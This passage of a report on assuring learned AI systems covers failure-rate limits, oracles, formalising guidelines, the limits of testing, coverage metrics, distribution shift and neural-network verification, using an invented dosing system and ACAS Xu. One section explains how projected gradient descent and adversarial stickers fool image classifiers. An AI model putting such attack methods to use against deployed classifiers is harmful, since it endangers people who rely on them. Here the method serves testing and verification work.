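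To apply this principle, engineers need believable failure rates for every component, including the software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a system that fails if component C fails, or if both a piece of software and its mechanical backup fail. C fails with probability 10⁻⁵ and the backup with probability 10⁻². Engineers often enter an absurdly low figure for software, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes C appear to cause almost all of the risk. But if they can justify only 10⁻² for the software, it and its backup fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, ten times as often as C, so engineers who relied on the lower figure would have spent their money on the wrong component.

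#### An absolute limit or better than people

Another possible standard is that the system should do better than the people who do the job now. This standard is easy to explain, and it prevents a hospital from rejecting an improvement because it isn't perfect. But the public may expect much more. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that being ten times safer than human drivers is "nowhere near good enough". Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and Diess thought even 320 deaths caused by driverless cars would be a disaster.

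Bloomfield and Rushby therefore find it plausible that self-driving cars will have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Americans have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles driven, or about 3 per 10 million hours at 30 miles an hour. Dividing that rate by 100 or 1,000 gives a limit about as strict as the limit for aircraft, or stricter.

Some failures are also unacceptable even when a system does well on average. In December 2025 a US regulator disclosed that the driverless taxi company Waymo had recalled software that could make its cars pass stopped school buses, a case that Dai and colleagues cite as rare but serious. A system can also do well on average while putting one group at greater risk. In the first set of invented figures for the dosing system, it harmed 0.6 patients in 100,000 overall, but one in 1,000 of those who had severe kidney disease and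 took a certain antibiotic. If doctors harm one in 10,000 in every group, the system is about 17 times safer than doctors overall but ten times more dangerous for those patients.

Comparing a system with people is therefore a reasonable way to decide whether to start using it, provided that the hospital also makes the comparison for each vulnerable group. The comparison can't replace an absolute limit, because current practice may be too dangerous. Setting the limit is a social and political choice, as Bloomfield and Rushby emphasise, because the people who bear a risk are often not the ones who benefit. The public can't accept or reject a vendor's proposed rate without knowing whether it is per dose, per patient or per year.

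### Defining the right answer, or only some wrong ones

A full specification for the dosing system would give the right dose for every possible patient. If anybody could write one, the hospital wouldn't need a trained model. People can write partial properties, which rule out some of the wrong answers. For example, the properties might require that the dose never be above 15 milligrams, never be more than double the previous day's, and be zero if a doctor has recorded active bleeding.

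A system that always proposes a dose of zero would satisfy all of these requirements, but its patients would develop clots. The hospital therefore also needs a minimum dose for patients who require treatment. Ashmore makes a similar point about software that shuts equipment down in an emergency. Engineers who show that it always acts when it should must also consider the effects of an unnecessary shutdown.

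#### Who decides whether an answer was right

Many harmful doses would pass every such check. To count them, testers need an oracle, a way to tell whether each output is correct, and finding a good one is often harder than running the tests. Ashmore describes an easy case, a control algorithm with a formal specification that a computer could execute to check the algorithm's output. Even there, the oracle took up most of the computing time. Each processor core could run about a million cases a second without it, and 320 with it.

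No such specification exists for the right dose, so the hospital must rely on specialists, who make mistakes. Suppose they review a million proposals from a system exactly at the limit, of which ten are harmful. If they wrongly condemn one in 1,000 harmless doses, they will report about 1,000 of them as harmful, and the system's error rate will look about 100 times higher than it is. A second panel can correct this by rechecking the condemned doses. That won't find the harmful doses that the first panel passed, which are among nearly a million others. The hospital could estimate how many the specialists miss by secretly adding some doses known to be harmful to the proposals they review.

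Judging proposed doses by what happens to the patient has a different weakness, although it looks more objective. If a pharmacist corrects a proposal, nobody finds out what the original dose would have done, so outcomes are known only for the proposals that looked safe enough to give.

#### When experts disagree

Suppose three specialists review another million proposals. At least one of them calls 200 harmful, at least two call 8 harmful, and all three call 3 harmful. The failure rate is then 20, 0.8 or 0.3 per 100,000, so the system exceeds the limit under the first definition and meets it under the other two. Any of the three definitions could be defensible, but the hospital has to choose one before it sees the results. If a vendor reports a single error rate from a panel of experts without reporting how often they disagreed, the hospital can't tell how much the choice of definition mattered.

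Written guidelines don't always resolve such disagreements. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, compared the recommendations in 12 Chinese guidelines on one class of diabetes drugs. In 37 pairs, two recommendations gave opposite advice for exactly the same patients. In 2,442 pairs, the advice conflicted only for patients who met both sets of conditions, such as those with both kidney disease and low blood pressure. For such a patient, the drug may protect the kidneys in the long term but endanger the circulation immediately. No system can follow both recommendations, so someone has to decide which takes priority before anyone can count errors.

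#### Why nobody can define a pedestrian

In perception tasks, people may agree on nearly every answer and still be unable to write down a rule. A self-driving car receives a camera image as a grid of numbers, and no formula for those numbers defines a pedestrian. A pedestrian may be crouching, half hidden by a van or wearing a costume, and a life-size photograph of a person isn't a pedestrian. A rule precise enough to cover all these cases would itself be a pedestrian detector, which someone would then have to check.

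Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead. For example, the car could be required to keep a minimum distance from any object while moving, a rule that can be written without defining a pedestrian. This makes the specification much easier to write, but the perception problem remains. The car can keep its distance only from objects that its sensors detect, so anyone who claims that it follows the rule must still show that the sensors detect everything that matters. The rule may also be too strict, because it applies even to harmless objects such as plastic bags.

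#### Constraints on meaning and on feasibility

Dai and colleagues distinguish semantic constraints, which govern the meaning or quality of a system's output, from structural constraints, which determine whether anyone can carry out an action. For the invented system, the requirement that a dose be suitable for a frail patient is semantic, while the requirement that it be a whole number of half-milligram tablets is structural, because a nurse with only those tablets can't give 3.7 milligrams even if that dose would be suitable. Some structural constraints apply to many decisions together. For example, a pharmacy may have enough stock for any one of fifty doses but not for all fifty.

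Dai and colleagues warn that neither instructions to a generative model nor penalties during training enforce either kind of constraint. A program can usually check structural constraints exactly, so they are natural to enforce separately. But passing those checks is easy to mistake for evidence of safety. If a vendor reports that every proposal passed its checks, the hospital should find out whether any of them concerned the patient.

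### How errors enter when people turn written rules into logic

Hospitals already have written dosing rules, and a language model can translate them into logic that a computer can check. But a written rule can be ambiguous, as in this invented example: "Reduce the dose for patients who are over 75 or have kidney disease and take antibiotics." This could mean reducing the dose for everyone over 75, and also for patients with kidney disease who take antibiotics. It could also mean reducing the dose only for patients who take antibiotics and are either over 75 or have kidney disease. An 80-year-old who takes no antibiotics would get a lower dose only under the first reading. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that it isn't always possible to identify a single formal meaning for a sentence.

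Models also make mistakes when the meaning is clear. Xie and Du had a language model translate recommendations from their diabetes guidelines into rules, and an expert in medicine and data science compared 565 of the rules with the originals. About 80% were correct. Of the 111 that weren't, 63 had lost their context. A recommendation under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) could become a rule for all patients because the model had left out the heading. Other rules reversed a comparison or turned "should be considered" into a firm recommendation.

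Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) tried the same thing with British cancer guidelines in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, and omissions were again the most common error. Three clinicians judged the rules and found about 55% of the lung cancer rules correct on average. One guideline for pancreatic cancer says to offer a scan before draining the bile duct. The model consistently failed to represent the draining as a separate step, so its rules didn't capture the order of the two procedures.

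Gupta and colleagues also warn that the type of logic they used treats any fact missing from a patient's record as false. If the invented hospital did the same, it would assume that a patient whose list of medicines omitted antibiotics was taking none, and would give the full dose. The logic should have a separate value for "unknown", and the hospital should decide what happens when it occurs.

A translation can also add conditions that aren't in the original. *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports that language models translating legal texts into logic added assumptions that the texts didn't support. An added condition can be as dangerous as a missing one, because the rule then no longer applies to some of the patients it was meant to protect.

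A computer can accept a translation that has the wrong meaning, because it checks only the grammar. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested translations of mathematical statements into Lean. The computer accepted 87.2% of the translations produced by the study's own system, but only 57.7% passed a check of their meaning. Human reviewers attributed most of the difference to real translation errors and the rest to mistakes in the meaning check.

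A stronger test is to translate the logic back into English, translate that into logic again, and have a program check whether the two logical versions are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applied this test to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Before any repairs, the two versions were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. The best combination of models and repairs raised this to about 95% for the wildlife rules. The hardest rules to repair included those with exceptions, combinations of "and" and "or", and thresholds that depended on another quantity.

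If the two versions disagree, something went wrong, but they can also agree when the translation is wrong, because both may omit the same condition. Amrollahi and colleagues also compared the English texts automatically, and about 16% of the rules that had passed still appeared to have changed meaning, though this comparison was unreliable. They advise against using such translations in safety-critical systems without independent expert review.

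Newer models seem to do better. In *Beyond Compilation*, GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by two models released after it, and a review classified only four of those as translation errors. But no model can resolve the sentence about antibiotics by translating it more carefully, because only the people who wrote it know what they meant. So the invented hospital should show its pharmacists a set of test patients, including one on each side of every threshold, one for every exception, and some with missing facts. If the pharmacists' answer differs from the computer's, there is a mistake in the translation, the original rule or the pharmacists' understanding of the rule.

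### The claim written out

The invented hospital can now replace its one-line limit with a claim that someone could test:

> For adults on the hospital's own wards, with the current mix of patients, the system proposes a harmful dose in at most one case in 100,000, with 95% confidence. A dose is harmful if at least two of three specialists, reviewing the same chart independently, judge that it would put the patient at serious risk of bleeding or clotting.

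Missed and late proposals need a separate limit, as does the error rate for patients who have severe kidney disease and take the antibiotic. The hospital can require no violations of fixed properties such as the 15-milligram maximum. The 95% figure is enough only if the hospital can also stop bad doses before they reach patients.

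## Why the inputs and outputs cannot all be tested

The most direct way to check the hospital's claim would be to run the system on every possible patient and count the harmful doses. Even if the system read only five numbers (age, weight, kidney function, the latest clotting test and the previous dose) and each could take 1,000 values, there would be 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, possible patients. Checking them all at a million a second would take about 32 years. Adding a list of twenty other medicines, each of which a patient either takes or doesn't, would multiply the number of possible patients by about a million, and checking them all would take about 33 million years.

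Those figures leave out the time needed to judge the answers. At the 320 cases a second that Ashmore's oracle allowed, testing every combination of the five numbers alone would take one processor core about 100,000 years. The hospital's oracle is a panel of three specialists, which would be much slower.

### Images, text and sequences of decisions

Systems that read images or text have far more possible inputs. (A token is a word or part of a word, and the vocabulary is the list of tokens that a model can use.)

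| Input | Calculation | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Five dosing numbers with 1,000 values each | 1,000⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades | 256⁷⁸⁴ | about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ |
| Text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 | 200,000¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 10⁵³⁰¹ |

The image in the table is just big enough for one handwritten digit. For a colour frame of 480 by 640 pixels from a car's camera, the number of possible images has about 2.2 million digits.

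Most of these images look like static and most of the texts are gibberish. No system will ever receive them, so the counts overstate how much testing is needed. But testers can't leave out the irrelevant images without a rule for recognising the relevant ones, and they can't write that rule for the same reason that nobody can define a pedestrian.

If the dosing system proposes between 0 and 15 milligrams in half-milligram steps, it has only 31 possible outputs. A language model that writes 1,000 tokens could produce any text of that length, and thousands of those texts may be acceptable answers to the same question. The model may also answer the same question differently next time, because it chooses its output partly at random. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, point out that people use these models so much that outputs too unlikely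 to appear in testing will still appear in use. For example, if one answer in ten million is dangerous, a test of 100,000 answers has about a 1% chance of including a dangerous one, but a service that gives a billion answers a day will give about 100 dangerous ones daily.

A decision can also change the next input. Today's dose affects tomorrow's clotting test, which the system then reads. With 31 possible doses a day, a ten-day stay has about 8 × 10¹⁴ possible sequences of doses for one patient. Old records are a poor guide to these sequences because they show how patients responded to doses that doctors chose. If the system tends to propose slightly higher doses than doctors would, by the fourth day its patients may have clotting results that are rare in the records. Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argue that any measure of whether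 testing is adequate must consider sequences of inputs as well as combinations.

For a system that operates in an open environment, even the list of inputs may be incomplete. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could define all the variables that matter to a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic. In San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian, who landed under a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi then dragged the pedestrian for several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether any test set would have included such an accident.

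### Why ordinary systems need fewer tests

Testing can work even when the number of possible inputs is huge. Engineers test a bridge under only a few of the infinitely many loads it could carry, because physics ensures that if it sags slightly under 30 tonnes and slightly more under 40, it won't collapse under 35.

The same reasoning would work for a dosing formula if the hospital knew how fast its output could change. Suppose that the dose can change by at most L milligrams for each kilogram of body weight, and that the hospital tests weights h kilograms apart. No untested weight is then more than h/2 from a tested one, so

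difference from the nearest tested dose ≤ L × h/2

If L is 0.1 and h is 10, the dose for an untested weight is within half a milligram of a dose that the hospital has checked. With similar limits for the other inputs, the hospital could test 20 values of each, which makes 3.2 million cases and takes about three seconds at a million a second. The differences from the five inputs add up, so it might want more closely spaced tests, but even 100 values of each input would take less than three hours. (This doesn't rescue image systems. Testing only black and white for each of 784 pixels still leaves about 10²³⁶ images.)

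Conventional software can change its answer abruptly, for example if it has a separate rule for patients over 75. But programmers can read the rule and test a patient on each side of the threshold. Patients whose cases follow the same path through the code form a class of equivalent inputs, which a few tests can represent. The code also shows which inputs can affect each other, so testers can skip many combinations.

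A neural network, the usual kind of learned model, offers much less help. It consists of many small units called neurons, each of which combines numbers from other units and passes on a result. NIST explains that its behaviour depends on connections formed from large amounts of data, not on coded logic. No line in it contains the rule for patients over 75, and Bensalem and colleagues note that its neurons lack the clear meaning of a program's variables. Most networks are mathematically continuous, but their outputs can change so steeply that any provable value of L is too large to be useful. Developers hope that a model that works on its training examples will work on all similar ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby know of no strong method to guarantee this.

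#### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. People usually can't see the alteration, but the model's answer may change completely. Bloomfield and Rushby describe patterns that fool a particular image classifier when laid over any image, and small pictures that, when stuck to a traffic sign, make a classifier misread it.

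One standard method of attack, projected gradient descent, starts with an image x and looks for a change δ that solves

maximise error(x + δ), changing no pixel by more than ε

The attacker calculates whether making each pixel lighter or darker would increase the model's error, changes every pixel slightly in that direction, and repeats. Tiny changes are enough because their effects add up. For example, a much simplified model might compute a score by adding some of 784 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and subtracting the rest. If the attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 7.84. If random noise changes every pixel by 0.01, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.28.

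A tester who tries random variations of an image may therefore approve a model that an attacker can easily fool. Adversarial examples show that a right answer on one input does not guarantee a right answer on a nearly identical one. They are much weaker evidence of how often a model fails in ordinary use, because thousands of small changes very rarely combine by chance to cause an error.

Unstable classifications can be dangerous even without an attack. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. During the last 5.6 seconds, the car classified her successively as a vehicle, "other", a vehicle, a bicycle, unknown and a bicycle. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, it never determined her path. They blame a particularly poor method of combining the sensor data, so the classifiers were only part of the problem.

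The dosing model takes only a few numbers as input, so small changes to them can add up less than small changes to the many pixels of an image. But safe doses for patients weighing 70 and 72 kilograms don't guarantee a safe dose at 71 unless someone shows that the model's recommended dose can't change too sharply between those weights.

### Narrowing the operational domain

A system that operates in fewer conditions is easier to assure. Bloomfield and Rushby note that driving is easier on freeways or in traffic jams than on city streets, so engineers might assure a car only for the easier conditions and require it to disengage elsewhere. An automated shuttle bus with its own isolated track might not need sophisticated AI perception.

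For the invented dosing system, halving the range of each of the five inputs would cut the number of cases by a factor of 32, but testing the remaining cases would still take a year. The hospital would benefit more from having fewer hazards to consider. Its patients would also be more alike, so each test would reveal more about the other cases.

However, the system now has to recognise when a case is outside its domain, and that recognition needs assurance too. A patient's age is easy to check, but it is harder to confirm that the patient takes no antibiotics if the list of medicines may be incomplete. Seshia and colleagues suggest identifying assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for safety and that the system can monitor as it runs. Narrowing the domain may also exclude the patients whose doses are hardest to get right.

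Bloomfield and Rushby take the idea further with "micro-ODDs". An ODD, or operational design domain, is the motor industry's term for an operational domain. They propose giving a car several simple backup systems, each for one narrow set of conditions. In traffic, the backup might be a forward-looking radar that triggers the brakes. On a highway, it might use cameras and AI-free software to look further ahead and slow the car. Each backup should then give fewer false alarms and intervene more gently than a single backup for all conditions. A separate detector would choose between them. It would also have to be trustworthy, though Bloomfield and Rushby think its task is fairly simple. The proposal narrows the backup's job, but the AI model still has to handle every condition in which the car drives.

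### Covering combinations of a few factors

Some software fails only when several conditions occur together, such as "altitude = 0 AND volume < 2.2", an example from NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*. In studies of ordinary software, NIST found that most failures involve only one or two factors and progressively fewer involve three or more. It has never seen a failure that required more than six. If this pattern holds, testers need to cover every combination of values for every set of six factors, but they can skip most of the possible complete inputs.

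For n factors with v values each, NIST gives the number of combinations of t factors as

vᵗ × n! / (t! (n − t)!)

Ten factors with four values each have more than a million complete combinations, but only 7,680 combinations of values for three factors at a time. Each test covers 120 of these, so at least 64 tests are needed, and a carefully chosen set need not be far larger. The number of tests grows slowly with the number of factors but quickly with the number of values, so NIST recommends keeping to fewer than about ten values per factor. NIST calls such testing "effectively exhaustive", within reason, but acknowledges that it may miss some defects.

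The method works only if one test of each combination is enough. In conventional software, a combination that triggers a fault usually triggers it every time. In an earlier invented example, however, the dosing system proposed a harmful dose for one in 1,000 patients who had severe kidney disease and took a certain antibiotic. A test set that covered every pair of factors would include such a patient, but that patient would almost certainly get a safe dose. The hospital would have to test about 3,000 such patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

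Testers must also choose the factors. For a self-driving car, NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems CT4AIES* lists factors such as lighting, rain, fog, pedestrians, animals and road markings. These are much more useful than pairs of pixels, but testers will not test any factor they did not think of.

Combinations can also reveal gaps in a model's training data. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) measures the proportion of combinations in one set of data that are missing from another. If the dosing system's patients this month have 500 different pairs of characteristics, 25 of which never occurred in training, the measure is 25/500, or 0.05. A value of 0 means that every pair occurred in training, and 1 means that none did. Using handwritten digits, Cody and colleagues showed that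 combinatorial coverage can help testers select cases that stress a model.

Filling the gaps may not improve the model. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of data in which some combinations were more common than others. The imbalance sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and adding more data did not always remove the effect.

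### Searching for failures

Testers can also search for failures instead of spreading their tests evenly. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed To Make Person Detection More Robust* (2022) describes a search for natural alterations, corruptions and attacks that, when applied to images, greatly reduced a model's ability to detect people. The search found several thousand cases of incorrect behaviour. Retraining then improved a standard accuracy score by an average of 26% to 64%, depending on the kind of alteration.

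Such a search is a good way to improve a model, but its results are hard to turn into a failure rate. Several thousand failures could come from a dangerous system or from one that almost never fails in use, because the search deliberately looked at unusual images. If the search finds no failures, the system may be safe or the search may be weak. Some methods partly avoid this problem by recording how strongly they favour rare outputs, which lets Dorman and colleagues work out how often those outputs really occur.

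### Counting which neurons the tests activate

Programmers often measure the share of a program's lines that their tests run. This measure is almost useless for a neural network, because the same lines usually run for every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The 10,000 test images in a standard collection of handwritten digits activated only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks, which seemed to show how much those tests had missed.

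Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold used to measure it. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) give an example with six neurons in which coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at a threshold of 0.75. They also generated 2,095 sets of test images to find out whether raising coverage improves tests. Higher coverage correlated strongly with finding more defects in only 2 of 64 results, and it correlated with finding fewer in 33. It also tended to make the images less natural.

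Harel-Canada and colleagues counted only successful adversarial attacks as defects, so their result might not apply to other faults. But other evidence is also discouraging. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the faults that tests found and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of those faults. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites work by Yan and colleagues in which a search guided by coverage uncovered defects less effectively than one that followed the model's error directly, as the attack described earlier did. The person-detection study found no evidence that coverage helped make its models more robust.

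Newer measures also have problems. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a leading one, Neural Coverage, which measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so more testing appears to reduce coverage. The measure's designers therefore ignore any test that doesn't raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, it is 100 if the two larger outputs come first and 62.5 if the two smaller ones do. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same real images, scores differed by up to 10.4%.

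Kim and colleagues also defend coverage in part, because a set of tests made up entirely of strange cases might find many faults while leaving most ordinary cases untested. A good test set needs both to cover ordinary cases and to find faults, so a coverage measure is useful for finding gaps. But a hospital that wants to know how often patients will get harmful doses should still give little weight to a vendor's report of 95% neuron coverage.

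### When last year's patients differ from today's

Even a perfect test set reflects only the conditions in which it was collected. Distribution shift is a change, between collection and use, in the inputs that occur, how often they occur, or their correct answers. Bensalem and colleagues count it among the uncertainties that come from data. It's a particular concern for learned models because developers often choose them for open, changing environments.

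The failure probability per demand, Σ P(x) · F(x), depends on P(x), which changes when the mix of patients does. If the hospital opened a small kidney clinic, the share of patients with severe kidney disease who take the antibiotic might rise from 0.5% to more than 0.9%, which is enough to put the dosing system over its limit. The conclusion that the system is safe enough would then be wrong, even though every test result from last year would still be correct.

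F(x) can change even if the software doesn't. If the laboratory switches to a different clotting test, the same number may require a different dose, so an answer that was right last year could now be a failure. A newly approved medicine creates inputs that had zero probability when the hospital took its sample, so testing on that sample could not have included them.

The system can cause a shift too. Its doses change patients' clotting results, and its presence may change which patients doctors send to the ward. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that any statistical prediction from tests assumes the future will be like the past, and that somebody has to justify this assumption. The hospital can justify it only for a while, and then needs to watch for changes in use.

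### Working without exhaustive tests

Since the hospital can't check every patient in advance, it needs another basis for confidence in the model. It could prove a property for a whole region of inputs at once, such as that no patient who weighs between 60 and 80 kilograms will get more than 10 milligrams. Such a proof covers patients whom nobody has tested, but it requires a property that someone can state exactly and a model that a computer can analyse.

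Testers can sample patients from the operational profile even when nobody understands the model. This gives an estimate of how often the system fails, but no assurance about any particular patient. The estimate applies only while conditions resemble those in the sample.

The hospital can also avoid relying on every answer. It can let the system pass difficult cases to a doctor, and it can check each proposed dose before a nurse gives it. The invented system would probably need a proof that no dose exceeds the 15-milligram maximum, a sample to estimate how often lower doses are harmful, and a check that catches as many of the harmful ones as possible.

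## Proving a property for every input

Formal verification of a neural network starts with a region of inputs and a property that the output must have for every input in that region. For example, the invented hospital might set a 10-milligram maximum for patients who weigh between 60 and 80 kilograms.

A verifier, the program that does the checking, stops when it proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in the region whose output breaks the property), or runs out of time. A timeout leaves the question open and provides no evidence of safety. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it proves is true, and complete if it proves every property that is true. Incompleteness wastes people's time, but unsoundness is worse because it can lead to the approval of a dangerous system.

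### A small network worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. It has two neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.8)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

Each neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a type that is very common in real networks. It passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The task is to prove that y is always above 0.

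The quickest method is interval bound propagation, which calculates a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and so does h₁. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.8 lies between −0.3 and 0.1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.1. The lowest y that these ranges allow is 0.1 − 2 × 0.1 = −0.1, so the bounds neither prove nor disprove the property.

It isn't a counterexample either, because h₁ is 0.1 only when x₁ is 0.4, and h₂ is 0.1 only when x₁ is 0.6. Interval bounds treat the two neurons as if they could receive different values of x₁.

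Linear bound propagation keeps track of the shared inputs by limiting each neuron with a formula instead of a number. Write z for x₁ + x₂ − 0.8. Between z = −0.3 and z = 0.1, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points, which is z/4 + 0.075. Putting that line in place of h₂ gives

y ≥ (x₁ − x₂) − 2(z/4 + 0.075) = 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.25

The right-hand side has a minimum of exactly 0, when x₁ is 0.4 and x₂ is 0.3. That is a much better bound than −0.1, but the proof requires a bound above 0.

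What remains is to split the problem at the point where h₂ changes its behaviour. If x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.8, h₂ is 0 and y is x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.1. If x₁ + x₂ is more than 0.8, then

y = (x₁ − x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 0.8) = 1.6 − x₁ − 3x₂

and this is at least 1.6 − 0.6 − 0.9, or 0.1. Every input belongs to one of the two cases, so y is at least 0.1 throughout the region, which proves the property for infinitely many inputs in a few lines.

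A verifier can also split the input range into pieces. If it splits the range of x₁ at 0.5 and 0.55, plain interval bounds are enough to prove the property in each of the three pieces. Splitting works well for a network with five inputs but badly for one that takes images with thousands of pixels.

### Why the number of cases can explode

Real verifiers do the same thing on a larger scale. They carry linear bounds through the network layer by layer, adjusting their slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. If that bound is too loose to prove the property, they split on a neuron or an input and compute new bounds for each half. They discard the halves where the bound proves the property and split the others again. This is branch and bound, which the solver for the nurses' rota also used, and it works because each split removes a source of slack from the bounds.

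Only neurons that could be on either side of zero need splitting. In the worked example, h₁ was always positive, so one split was enough. With n neurons to split, there are up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about a million for 20 neurons and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300.

Better programming is unlikely to remove this difficulty altogether. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a method that was fast for every network would also be fast for a huge family of puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof turns one such puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clause:

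1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its three statements is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these results, so its output can reach the number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Most networks that people want to verify do not encode puzzles. In experiments by Katz and colleagues, splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often settled the rest. However, nobody can tell in advance how long a proof will take, and the time can differ enormously between two properties of the same network.

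### Networks that tell aircraft when to turn

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early design stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which its developers worried was too much for certified aircraft hardware. They trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, and together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Two more quantities, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft could be at the same altitude, determine which of the 45 networks to use. The network scores five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system picks the one with the lowest score.

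Earlier verifiers could handle perhaps 20 neurons, and each of these networks has 300. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, extends the standard method for solving linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to differ from the value its input should produce, then tries to repair the mismatch, and splits into cases only after five failed repairs of the same neuron. They used it to check ten properties, some of them on dozens of networks, and got 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts. The proofs of one property took an average of 2.7 hours per network.

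One proved property was that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead in certain positions. The verifier also found 36 counterexamples. One revealed a network that disagreed with the original table and needed retraining. The other 35 were all for a single property, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the fault in those 35 cases was in the property rather than the network.

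None of these proofs established that the aircraft would avoid a collision, because they concern one piece of advice at a time and a collision depends on a series of turns. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, added equations for how the aircraft move. Their assumptions favored the system: perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards, second by second, from every situation in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, to see whether the system could have led there from a safe distance.

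The system could cause a near collision, and the search usually found one in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. Bak and Tran proved that a version that rounds its inputs to a grid is safe, but only when the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They found another near collision just below that speed range.

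In simulations where the two aircraft were closing in altitude, 1.5 million random encounters contained an average of 0.07 near collisions, so most runs of that size would have missed the failures. The original developers had evaluated the networks with the same number of simulated encounters. This is a strong argument for proof over testing, as long as the proof is about collisions.

### The 2026 competition

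Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers at an annual competition called VNN-COMP. It ranked 13 tools in July 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The main part of the 2026 contest had 3,373 instances across 24 benchmarks, each instance consisting of one network, one property and a time limit.

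α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, won in both years. In 2026 it solved 94% of the instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. PyRAT came third with 79%.

These percentages make verification look easier than it is. Nearly a third of the instances came from one benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Without that benchmark its share was 91%. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple, which looks for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without any splitting, still solved 46%. The harder benchmarks give a better idea of the limits:

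| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80%, all counterexamples |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62% |

Verification of ACAS Xu has become much faster. Three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, although some had originally taken days or never finished.

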